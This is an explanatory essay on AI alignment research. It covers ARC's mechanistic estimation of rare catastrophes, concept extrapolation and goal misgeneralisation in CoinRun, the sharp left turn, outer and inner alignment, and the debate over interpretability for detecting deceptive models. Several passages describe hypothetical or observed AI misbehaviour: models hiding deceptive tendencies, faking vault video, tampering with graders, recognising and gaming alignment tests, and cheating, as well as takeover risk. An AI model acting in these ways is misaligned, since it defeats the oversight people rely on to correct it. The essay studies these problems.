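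Knowing how the model works could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three unrelated conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. Its probability is then one in 10¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe it by sampling. Someone who knows about the three conditions could instead measure how often each one holds, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

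ARC's *matching sampling principle* says that knowing a network's structure should always let people do at least this well:

- Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output.
- For any network, there is an explanation of roughly the network's own size, or smaller, that allows a "mechanistic" method to be at least as accurate in about the same time.

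The explanation could meet this condition just by containing the answer, so the full version requires the method to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means never assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0. Somebody checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would put it at 0.0001, because it changes the estimate only for the 100 inputs checked and keeps 0 for the rest. Although this estimate looks foolish, the method avoids an assumption that a deceptive AI can exploit. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes there must be a short explanation, and with that explanation the method would give the right answer.

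These explanations are for algorithms to use, so they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The reporter in the vault example was supposed to answer people's questions in words, whereas ARC's new methods would produce numbers, such as the probability of a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

ARC has since made this work for the simplest networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests ways to estimate the average output of networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best methods calculate how averages, spreads and correlations change from one layer to the next, without ever running the network. They beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

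The methods did even better on rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computing, ARC's method sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. It often took longer to run than sampling, though the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

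A network with random weights hasn't learned anything that it could fail to report. In a trained network, a few complicated correlations can matter a great deal, and the method would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. It expects the second step, updating the explanation each time training changes the network, to be much harder.

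Experiments on small language models had already shown how hard it is to do better by reasoning about a model's internals than by running it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) summarizes some of these experiments, which ARC's Jacob Hilton described in a talk. The team estimated the probability of very rare outputs from trained models with one to four layers. ARC's attempts to extrapolate from the models' internal activity beat ordinary sampling. But the most accurate methods used importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having chosen them.

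### What ARC calls central, optional and on hold

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists the components of the plan as described by one researcher, who does not speak for the whole organisation.

| Ingredient | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimates for many kinds of network | Central, with the most progress |
| Finding structure as training adds it to a network | Central, but ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
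| Handling real-world data | Needed; ARC has spent little time on it but now has well-defined questions |
| Deciding what behaviour to reward | Needed; in the researcher's view the most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Optional, and mostly "on the back burner" |

So anomaly detection, which ARC developed as an answer to ELK, has become optional. The researcher can't begin to explain how it would work and says that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, although some colleagues remain optimistic. ARC still has a use for it because a clever enough AI could fool whatever program decides which outputs count as catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* proposes anomaly detection as the remedy.

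Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and now describes its research as a backup plan. *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if they don't, developers might apply them badly and lose control. ARC's plan requires that everything a network does has a good explanation and that finding these explanations is feasible. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

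These figures support ARC's research but don't show that it is necessary. Explaining neural networks is one part of ARC's own plan, and Christiano estimates that existing methods probably won't fail in the way that would make a new one essential. The case for the research depends on how bad a takeover would be and how few people are preparing for existing methods to fail. He also expects that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

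ARC still faces the problem of the hidden theft. In reply to a reader, Christiano explained that a successful estimator would never report that a model was trying to take over. But people could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and its estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt began. This would fail if the takeover was so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. To cover that case, people would also need to ask about the causes of what they observe. Christiano thinks the estimator would provide most of what people need without this, and has left the rest for later.

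## Subproblems that may be as large as the whole problem

For ARC, explaining neural networks is one part of a longer plan. Other researchers have chosen a subproblem that they think would nearly complete the plan by itself. If X is sufficient as well as necessary, a solution to X also yields a solution to the full problem. The earlier ceiling on the difficulty of X then has a counterpart:

difficulty of the full problem ≤ difficulty of X + cost of getting from X to a full solution

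If it takes little work to turn a solution to subproblem X into a solution to the full problem, and vice versa, X is about as hard as the full problem. Choosing X then saves work only if people find the problem easier to attack in that form.

Solving a subproblem can be enough to solve the whole problem, yet take less work than solving the whole problem directly. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, but anyone who can square numbers can also multiply any two numbers with a little adding, subtracting and halving. For numbers up to 1,000, a printed table of products needs about half a million entries, even without repeats, while a table of squares that gives the same products needs only 2,000.

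Other restatements are useless because they don't identify anything to work on. For example, making all the right arrangements is both necessary and sufficient for a family to settle abroad, but the family can't start until it knows what those arrangements are.

### Armstrong's case for concept extrapolation

Bensinger accepted Stuart Armstrong's "value extrapolation" as a necessary subproblem but considered it the wrong place to put effort. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong calls solving it "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". He and Rebecca Gorman had just founded Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, to work on it.

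*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023) uses the changing definition of death to illustrate the problem. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then medicine advanced, and some people whose hearts had stopped were walking around the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for stopping their patients' hearts.

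Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they redefined death in terms of the brain. When an AI's goals depend on the concept, this is called value extrapolation. MIRI's diamond maximiser faces an extreme case when it learns that atoms have parts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts such cases on the same scale as deciding whether a car painted a new colour is still a car.

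Some researchers hope to postpone the question of values. They would first learn to make a powerful AI do one limited task safely. In the standard example, which Soares describes, the AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Armstrong argues that even this task requires human values:

1. A superintelligent AI can't avoid affecting the world, if only by accident.
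2. People therefore need it to avoid large or dangerous effects.
3. No physical measure picks out those effects. Suppose the AI's work shifts the Earth's balance slightly, which will change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison, so an AI that minimised physical disturbance might kill everybody to correct the orbits.
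4. "Large" and "dangerous" must therefore mean large and dangerous by human standards.
5. The AI will face situations that no human has ever judged, so it has to extend those standards correctly.

People can already give good examples of low-impact or helpful behaviour in familiar situations, but attempts to extend those examples to unfamiliar situations fail. Armstrong thinks solving this problem would be almost sufficient for alignment, because an AI that could extend the examples well would need only some basic information about human values to be aligned, even if it were very powerful.

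### How much of human values does a safe AI need?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that "dangerous" depends on human values and that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about them. He considered this a very weak conclusion, since even the language model GPT-3 contained a lot of that information. It doesn't follow that people must build all of human values into an AI, including the right answer to every exotic philosophical case.

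Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and both would lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah suggested that the AI could behave like a well-motivated human assistant, who would describe both options truthfully and ask people to choose. If their answer depended on the order of the questions, the assistant would ask how they wanted to be asked. If that failed too, it could pick at random or take an average.

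Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the related point that an AI could learn what most people regard as acceptable behaviour by watching a lot of YouTube videos. Learning more complicated norms would take more videos, but Byrnes doesn't think it would be any harder to make the AI *want* to follow them. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes a similarly modest view that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not about loving humanity.

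Armstrong had asked readers to tell him if he was working on something unnecessary, and he and Gorman examined the best alternatives readers offered. They replied to Byrnes that an AI could use abnormal methods while appearing to behave normally. For example, it might persuade someone with an ordinary explanatory video whose colours happen to hypnotise that one viewer.

They replied to Shah that asking for guidance is safe only if the AI already has good motives. An AI that cared only about getting human feedback might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always gave it. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually pointless, but it matters a lot if there is a cat between the AI and the wall.

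Armstrong and Gorman wrote that both sides agreed an AI could be aligned without knowing all human values, as long as it could work out the ones it needed. They still doubted that a system of human feedback could be enough for the AI to work those out.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much X includes.

| What the AI must do | Is it necessary? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contain information about human values | Almost certainly | No, because a manipulative AI would have it too |
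| Want to help, and know when to ask and what the answers mean | Probably, if the AI relies on guidance | Shah thinks it may be |
| Pursue human values, extended correctly to every situation it might bring about | Not if Shah's assistant would work | Nearly |

The planetary orbits example supports the first row and perhaps some of the second, but the "almost sufficient" claim is most convincing for the third. Armstrong can still defend the necessity claim by counting Shah's assistant as a case of concept extrapolation. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes corrigibility as what you get by extending the concept of a well-intentioned assistant to superhuman AI. But if Shah's approach is one way of solving concept extrapolation, the necessity of solving it is no reason to prefer Armstrong's research to Shah's.

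A reader of *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI* asked how Armstrong would know when he had solved the problem. The obvious test was whether the AI did things that people judged to be good, but that is basically a test for alignment. Armstrong compared it to the Moon landing. In 1968 NASA hadn't landed anybody, but it had solved many of the related problems and had plans for likely trouble. In the same way, he would want to see several things:

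- The method works wherever people can test it completely, for instance by having an AI run a school on a given list of moral principles.
- Strong theoretical arguments cover the extreme cases.
- People have tried to break the method and failed.
- Researchers find what they expect when they look inside the AI.

The reader replied that alignment researchers already look for most of these, and Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel. In this respect, restating the problem had not made it easier, because people would recognise a solution to X by much the same signs as a solution to alignment.

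### What Aligned AI demonstrated

One practical advantage of the restatement is that people can study small versions of it. Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, so he treats it largely as an experimental question.

Armstrong started with images. In one exercise, a picture of a zero above another zero is labelled "zero", and a picture of a one above another one is labelled "one". The label might refer to the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If the AI is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can detect that the top and bottom digits sometimes differ, so it should consider both interpretations. He says this insight came from doing the experiments.

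Aligned AI's best-known result used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers move the coin, an agent with standard training tends to run past it and keep jumping against the right-hand wall. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

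Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let a *CoinRun* agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without telling it when it had succeeded. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these levels with the training levels and produced two possible goals, one of which amounted to going right and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued both goals. For another version, a person chose between the goals by looking at one picture for each, and the agent then trained on the chosen goal. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

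| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

ACE got the coin in an extra 12.6% of levels compared with the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement because they count only the margin over random moves (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). Half of the extra 12.6% came from the person's choice, and ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong regards asking a person as a stopgap. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the right goal onto the list of candidates, which ACE did here.

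The result is encouraging for one game, but it is far from covering the dangerous cases. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reports that the company wanted to cut the 50 practice levels to none, so that an AI would find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation. An AI would need that ability when it first had a real chance to escape human control. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell why it works.

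An ordinary method also works on this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to get it wherever it was. But the researchers had to know in advance to vary the coin's position. Nobody can list every ambiguity in a concept such as death or harm, so a method that finds the ambiguities itself would still be valuable.

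A reader of *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, Armstrong's announcement of the result, thought that sufficiently capable AI would solve the problem anyway. The reader argued that an AI becomes extremely dangerous only when it can do science, which requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same data and finding a way to test them. Such an AI would notice that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its training, and would find out which one people meant. It might, but if its goal is already to go right, it has no reason to act on what people meant.

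### Soares and the sharp left turn

In his essay on the sharp left turn, Soares argues that this will happen to very capable AI by default. His main analogy, like Christiano's, is human evolution. Apes had hunger and a sex drive because those drives left them with more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake.

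Soares thinks capabilities generalise better because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason and plan, and those lessons have a simple underlying logic, as arithmetic does. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those its developers intended. Better reasoning can even undo earlier training, because an AI that reasons well will realise that it can't achieve its goals after people shut it down. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* argues that aligned goals have to hold up against the power-seeking strategies that good reasoning leads to, which gets harder as the reasoning improves.

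CoinRun shows that a skill can generalise when the goal doesn't. Soares goes much further and expects a rapid change that breaks whatever alignment developers have achieved by then. He says he is summarising this position more than arguing for it, and writes that "every viable alignment plan will probably need to grapple with" the problem.

In his review of alignment plans, Soares used that claim against ARC's reporter, which was supposed to help people catch and correct bad intentions early. He objected that the AI's new abilities may not come from training, just as modern technology came from human culture, not human genes. Further training might then be unable to correct the AI quickly. The reporter might also stop understanding the AI's concepts, and a reporter clever enough to keep up would need to stay honest through a left turn of its own.

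In another of the review's imaginary dialogues, Vivek Hebbar says that every step of training teaches an AI a little about how to succeed and a little about what people value. He argues that with a perfect measure of good outcomes, developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training. His objections to both plans depend heavily on the forecast that ordinary training will not remain the main source of new abilities, so someone who expects that it will has much less reason to accept either objection.

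Armstrong believes that concept extrapolation would deal with the left turn, because the AI would update its goals whenever its model of the world changed. Soares was glad that people were trying this, but wasn't convinced. He thought an AI that asks about ambiguous cases was worth having, but that researchers would still need a way to make a highly capable AI pursue any chosen concept at all.

Unlike Armstrong, Soares calls his subproblem necessary but not sufficient. People would still have to make the AI correctable, decide what to aim it at and deal with the politics. But he counts any way to keep the AI aligned through the left turn, or to align it afterwards, as a solution. Aligning a very capable AI is most of the full problem. Asking whether a plan handles the left turn is therefore close to asking whether it solves alignment, and a plan that doesn't handle it can still solve an important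 part of the problem.

### Recognising a bottleneck

Christiano replied that Soares's criticism of ELK was too vague to help. He thinks researchers make progress by finding the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and working on those. To use the idea of a left turn, he would want to know what the new abilities look like, why they pose different problems from those in ordinary training, and why particular alignment methods would fail to keep up.

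Christiano said that ARC's failure stories already cover specific ways an AI might become capable far outside its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or continued trial and error after deployment. He had also considered several sources of ability other than training, including an AI that works out how to think better. Some raised real problems, but he saw none that would make ARC's approach unworkable. For example, if the AI was aligned before it changed how it thinks, it would try to choose ways of thinking that kept it aligned.

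Wentworth objected that finding a faithful concrete description of the problem may be the hard part. Researchers often notice that plans keep failing in similar ways before they can say exactly what the failures have in common. Wentworth would focus on that intuition and try to make it precise. Someone who insists on one concrete failure of one plan may end up with a description too narrow to apply to other plans. Wentworth compared ignoring such intuitions to saying we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete.

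Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean "formal". He wanted examples of the difficulty, an account of how it defeats particular plans, and a willingness to change one's mind if it turns out not to defeat them. He gave the example of a cryptographer who wants to stop attackers from secretly intercepting messages. A sceptic could correctly complain that the real difficulty is that security is hard, but the cryptographer would be the one making progress.

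Christiano also accepted that a bottleneck can be a pattern in many failures, as Wentworth's robust bottlenecks are, but he objected that the left turn didn't come from such a pattern. In his view, existing plans failed for more basic reasons, and nobody had shown him a plan that overcame the concrete difficulties and then failed because of a left turn.

That suggests what evidence could settle whether the left turn is a real bottleneck. If several very different plans passed every test that people could describe in detail, but all of them failed when an AI gained abilities in some new way, that would be the pattern Christiano found missing. If each failure instead had its own ordinary cause, and fixing the causes one by one kept working as AI improved, "the sharp left turn" would look like a name for several smaller problems.

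Some observations from 2025 and 2026 are relevant here, though none is decisive. In 2022, Soares predicted that models would do better on measures of alignment in ways that created a false sense of security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests but did worse when researchers suppressed its ability to recognise a test, which fits that prediction well. But the researchers could identify the cause and measure its effect, so this was also the kind of concrete difficulty that Christiano recommends studying.

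In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1, even when the prompt didn't mention a test. If alignment were already falling behind capabilities, one might expect the newer model to cheat more. However, Fable 5.2 may just have been better at detecting tests.

Soares also wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he didn't say which levels. A sceptic could argue that AI passed one of them when an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture. Soares could reply that he expected the turn when an AI mastered subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He admitted in 2022 that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late.

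The disagreement about method may be easier to settle. ARC now has to extend its estimates from networks with random weights to trained ones, and Christiano thinks that if this fails, the failure may well be clear within a year. If ARC's researchers get stuck on an obstacle they can state exactly, their method will at least have led them to the next problem to work on. If they get stuck and can't say what the obstacle is, that would support Wentworth's view that finding the right description is the hard part.

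## Subproblems that only some approaches must solve

Armstrong and Soares each argued that every solution to alignment has to deal with a particular subproblem. Other subproblems have come to look necessary with much less argument. Researchers who share a plan divide it into named parts, and then people who never chose the plan start treating those parts as parts of alignment itself. Statistics has a simpler example of an unnecessary step, in which people can prove mathematically exactly which step they can skip.

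### Vapnik's rule

Vladimir Vapnik, who helped found the mathematical theory of how machines learn from examples, gives a rule for solving problems with limited information in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999): "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". His main illustration is sorting things into two categories. Suppose a computer gets X-ray pictures that a doctor has labelled "cancer" or "no cancer", and has to label new ones. Each picture is a list x of n numbers.

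The classical method, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, starts by describing each category in full. Let p₁(x) be how common the picture x is among patients with cancer, p₂(x) how common it is among the others, and q the share of patients who have cancer. The rule that makes the fewest errors answers "cancer" whenever

q × p₁(x) ≥ (1 − q) × p₂(x)

The hard part is estimating p₁ and p₂, the probability densities of the two categories. A common shortcut is to assume that both are bell curves in n dimensions. Each category then has an average picture, m₁ or m₂, and a covariance matrix, S₁ or S₂, which is a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The rule becomes

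½(x − m₂)ᵀS₂⁻¹(x − m₂) − ½(x − m₁)ᵀS₁⁻¹(x − m₁) ≥ ½ ln(|S₁|/|S₂|) − ln(q/(1 − q))

The two terms on the left measure how far x is from the average of each category, allowing for how spread out the category is. The right-hand side is a constant. To use the formula, someone has to estimate n numbers for each average and n(n + 1)/2 for each matrix, or n(n + 3) in all. Even a tiny 16 × 16 pixel picture has n = 256 and needs 66,304 estimates. The estimates must also be very accurate, because inverting the matrices can greatly magnify small errors.

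The direct method skips the densities. It starts from a set of simple rules, such as "answer 'cancer' if w·x ≥ b", where w gives each of the n numbers a weight and b is a cutoff. It then looks for the w and b that minimise

(number of training pictures that the rule labels wrongly) / (number of training pictures)

That takes 257 numbers instead of 66,304.

The two methods can disagree even when n = 1. Suppose a blood test gives five healthy people readings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five ill people readings of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 26. Someone who fits a bell curve of the same width to each group puts the cutoff halfway between the averages of 3 and 12, at 7.5, which misclassifies the ill person with a reading of 7. Someone who only looks for a cutoff that separates the examples can choose 6 and get all ten right. The reading of 26 matters a lot for describing ill people but hardly at all for telling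 them apart from healthy ones.

Anyone who knows both densities can work out the boundary between the categories, but the boundary doesn't determine the densities, because many different pairs of densities have the same boundary. Estimating the densities is therefore sufficient for classification but not necessary.

*Universal Learning Technology* (Vapnik, 2005) takes the same idea further. A chemist who wants to know which of 634 particular molecules are active doesn't need a rule for every possible molecule. In a 2001 competition on such data, the winner got 68.1% right. Vapnik's method for learning a general rule got 74.5%, and a version that aimed only to classify the molecules in the test got 82.3%.

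But skipping the intermediate step can give worse results when examples are scarce. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares a direct method with naive Bayes, which estimates the densities but assumes that the n features are independent within each category. With unlimited data, the direct method is at least as accurate. But it may need a number of examples proportional to n, whereas naive Bayes can, under some conditions, need only a number proportional to log n. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies n by 1,000 but only doubles log n.

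### Where outer and inner alignment come from

Many alignment researchers divide their problem into two parts. Outer alignment means finding an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting the AI to pursue that objective. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own. Developers train a system with a loss function, which scores its outputs. The loss function may fail to capture what people want, and the system may learn a different goal from the one the loss function describes.

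Inner and outer alignment can each fail. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, as they intended, but it learned to run to the right, which was an inner alignment failure. In ARC's SmartVault, an AI that did pursue high ratings might fake the video and let a thief take the diamond, which would be an outer alignment failure.

Closing both gaps would be enough to give the AI the right goal, but that doesn't make it necessary. Training might produce good motives from a loss function that doesn't describe those motives at all.

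In an interview quoted in Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Christiano says he mostly uses the terms outer and inner alignment for one kind of strategy, a "two step plan". People first develop an objective that captures what they want, then build a system that has adopted it and isn't optimising for anything else. He doesn't think anyone can look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner alignment. Hubinger has also acknowledged that the terms presume this plan is the right way to build an aligned model, and calls that probably "our biggest mistake" in formulating them.

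### Turner's case against the division

Turner thinks that both steps are unnecessary and extremely hard. For example, an AI meant to make diamonds might have as its objective the number of diamonds that a very smart person would expect from a plan. If the AI fully adopted this objective, it would care about the person's estimates, not about diamonds. Some possible plans would trick the person into a wildly high estimate, and a superintelligent AI would look for those plans. Turner is 95% confident that every such objective has errors of this kind. To be safe, the grader would have to be right about every plan the AI could think of, which Turner calls "robust grading". Even if the grading procedure were perfect, the AI could raise its score by tampering with the physical machine that runs it.

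The alternative is to treat the loss function as a chisel, a tool that shapes an AI's motives but doesn't have to resemble them. During training, each reward strengthens the calculations that led to the rewarded action, so the loss function should be judged by the motives that build up. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though lifting the paws isn't the goal. Similarly, training with a reward that a clever AI could get by deception might still produce an AI that cares about diamonds and has no wish to deceive anybody.

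Turner also uses humans as evidence, since they have reward circuits in their brains but don't simply pursue reward. One woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve pain did find a way to stimulate intense pleasure with it, and she spent whole days pressing the button while neglecting her family. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to trigger his reward circuits. So human values arose without a robust objective, and people didn't adopt the objective that their reward circuits seem to encode. Turner counts this as roughly one bit of evidence against the two-step plan, which would turn even odds into two to one against it. That seems about right, because the argument relies on a single species whose brains learn differently from AI systems.

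The other evidence is that researchers have found no safe objective for making diamonds or copying a strawberry, let alone for human values. Since simple goals have proved as intractable as complicated ones, Turner suspects that the difficulty comes from robust grading itself. But it could also come from having to connect a human concept with the AI's model of the world, which all of these tasks require and which would be hard even if nobody tried to grade plans.

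### Can a part be harder than the whole?

According to Turner, robust grading "seems harder than the entire actual AI alignment problem". But a necessary subproblem can be harder than the full problem only by the work it takes to extract its solution from a solution to the full problem. So if Turner is right about how hard grading is, either alignment doesn't require robust grading or people have underestimated how hard alignment is.

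The inequality can't show which, but we can ask whether an aligned AI would contain a robust grader. Carlsmith's example of his friend Bob, who would not kill him given the chance, suggests that it need not. A good enough con artist could probably get Bob to approve a terrible plan, but Bob is still trustworthy because he doesn't search for plans that would fool him. Extracting a robust grader from Bob would mean turning him into a judge whom nobody could fool. That would be a large new project, so robust grading fails the test for a necessary subproblem.

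One reader of Turner's essay accepted that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions work like chisels, but concluded that alignment must be harder than people thought. If the loss function doesn't determine an AI's goals, developers have even less control over the result. This is compatible with Turner's conclusion, since alignment could be harder than it looks even if robust grading is unnecessary.

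Turner agrees that alignment is difficult, and thinks the bottleneck is learning to predict how rewards during training shape an AI's motives. This problem, too, arises only for approaches that train an AI with rewards or something similar. People who got the benefits they wanted from detailed emulations of human brains would not have to solve it.

### Keeping the division as one route

Researchers who keep the division mostly ask less of each part.

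- **Christiano** told Turner that the reward doesn't have to capture exactly what people want. It is enough if, in the situations the AI can reach, the AI can't predict where the two come apart.
- **Hubinger** now uses a looser definition. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, the aim is an AI that cares about gold coins, even if a fake display could fool the person who hands out the rewards. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger called a reasonable picture of his view, he still expects developers to need enough rewards to rule out other goals, such as silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.
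- **Daniel Ziegler** looks for two guarantees: that people can grade every training situation the AI can understand, and that the AI makes at least an adequate decision in every situation after training.

Turner finds Hubinger's version largely compatible with the chisel view. Ziegler's version still seems too strict to him, because he suspects that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some possible situation.

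Alignment can also be split into two parts that would clearly be sufficient together. People score whole policies, where a policy covers everything the AI would do in any situation, including very rare ones. The first part is to ensure that every policy with a nearly perfect score is good, and the second is to ensure that training finds one with such a score. Nobody knows how to do either for a powerful AI, but researchers can work on them separately.

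The division also has a practical advantage, because developers choose the rewards but can't directly set what an AI comes to value. Turner agrees that in chess, where a computer can determine exactly who has won, developers should simply reward winning and train the AI on that reward.

The need for robust grading therefore depends on how the AI will use the grades. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan, like the one in the SmartVault, needs scores that stay accurate for whatever plans its search finds. A developer who uses rewards to shape an AI's motives needs the rewards to be good enough while the AI is learning those motives, but not for every plan a superintelligence might later invent. If people limit an AI's opportunities so much that it has no good chance to misbehave, they may not need a perfect objective or an AI that has adopted one.

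### Does safety require looking inside the model?

Interpretability is a second subproblem with a strong claim to being necessary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) that we "will have to see inside AI models much more clearly" to deal with the risks of misalignment.

Amodei's argument starts from the fact that developers grow models more than they build them. They choose the training data and the general design, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge from training and could include a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Watching the model's behaviour is an unreliable way to detect such a tendency, because a deceptive model may hide it. Amodei compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

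He wants something like an MRI scan for AI. Developers would scan a model, fix any problems they found and scan it again. The scan should be a test the model hasn't been trained to pass. If developers trained the model directly on the results, it could learn to pass the scan while still having problems.

By April 2025, researchers could trace some of the steps in a model's thinking. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model first activated a "Texas" concept and then "Austin". Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small one might have a billion or more. Amodei strongly expected a reliable way to scan models to exist within 5 to 10 years. He worried that this would be too late, since AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for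 interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Amodei doesn't claim that interpretability is strictly necessary. He says that it isn't the only way to reduce risk and that every advance in it helps. A model could also be safe without anybody understanding it. As with MIRI's concepts, the case for interpretability is much stronger if the full problem includes being able to justify trusting the AI.

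### Nanda's reply: no method will be reliable enough

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, he wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he didn't expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise".

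One of Nanda's reasons is that it is very hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no sign of deception in a model may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. In the discussion of his post, one reader suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception it contains. Nanda answered that today's descriptions of a model can contain information that nobody has noticed, and that a superintelligence might deliberately hide something in the part people believe they understand. His main worry was whether anyone could understand that much of a model. Another reader said that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they tried to explain.

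These arguments show that interpretability probably won't be sufficient, but it could still be necessary. If Amodei is right that people can't safely use a superintelligence without a reliable way to inspect its internals, and Nanda is right that they won't have one, then people shouldn't build a superintelligence yet.

Nanda rejects the special status of interpretability for a different reason. He thinks people came to see interpretability as the one true path because they noticed the flaws of methods that study only behaviour but didn't hold interpretability to the same standard. He recommends a portfolio that would include tricking a model into revealing its intentions and training it to be more forthcoming. If two behavioural checks each miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and fail independently, together they miss it 4% of the time. A third independent check that looks inside the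 model, with the same miss rate, would cut this to 0.8%. Interpretability would then be well worth having, though the behavioural checks would give some protection without it. The gain would be much smaller if a model that fooled one check tended to fool the others.

Some critics think even this gives interpretability too much credit. An earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it, especially when dealing with deception. A reader of Nanda's post who works on AI control (preventing harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it) pointed out that people may want to safely use a model they already know is scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help with that.

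### From full understanding to useful tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since changed its work to fit this view. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers work it can check on proxy tasks. The change was influenced in part by Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

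In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda called himself a "big convert" to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise something, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. Probes follow Vapnik's rule, because sorting requests into harmful and harmless requires only a boundary between them, not a full description of the network.

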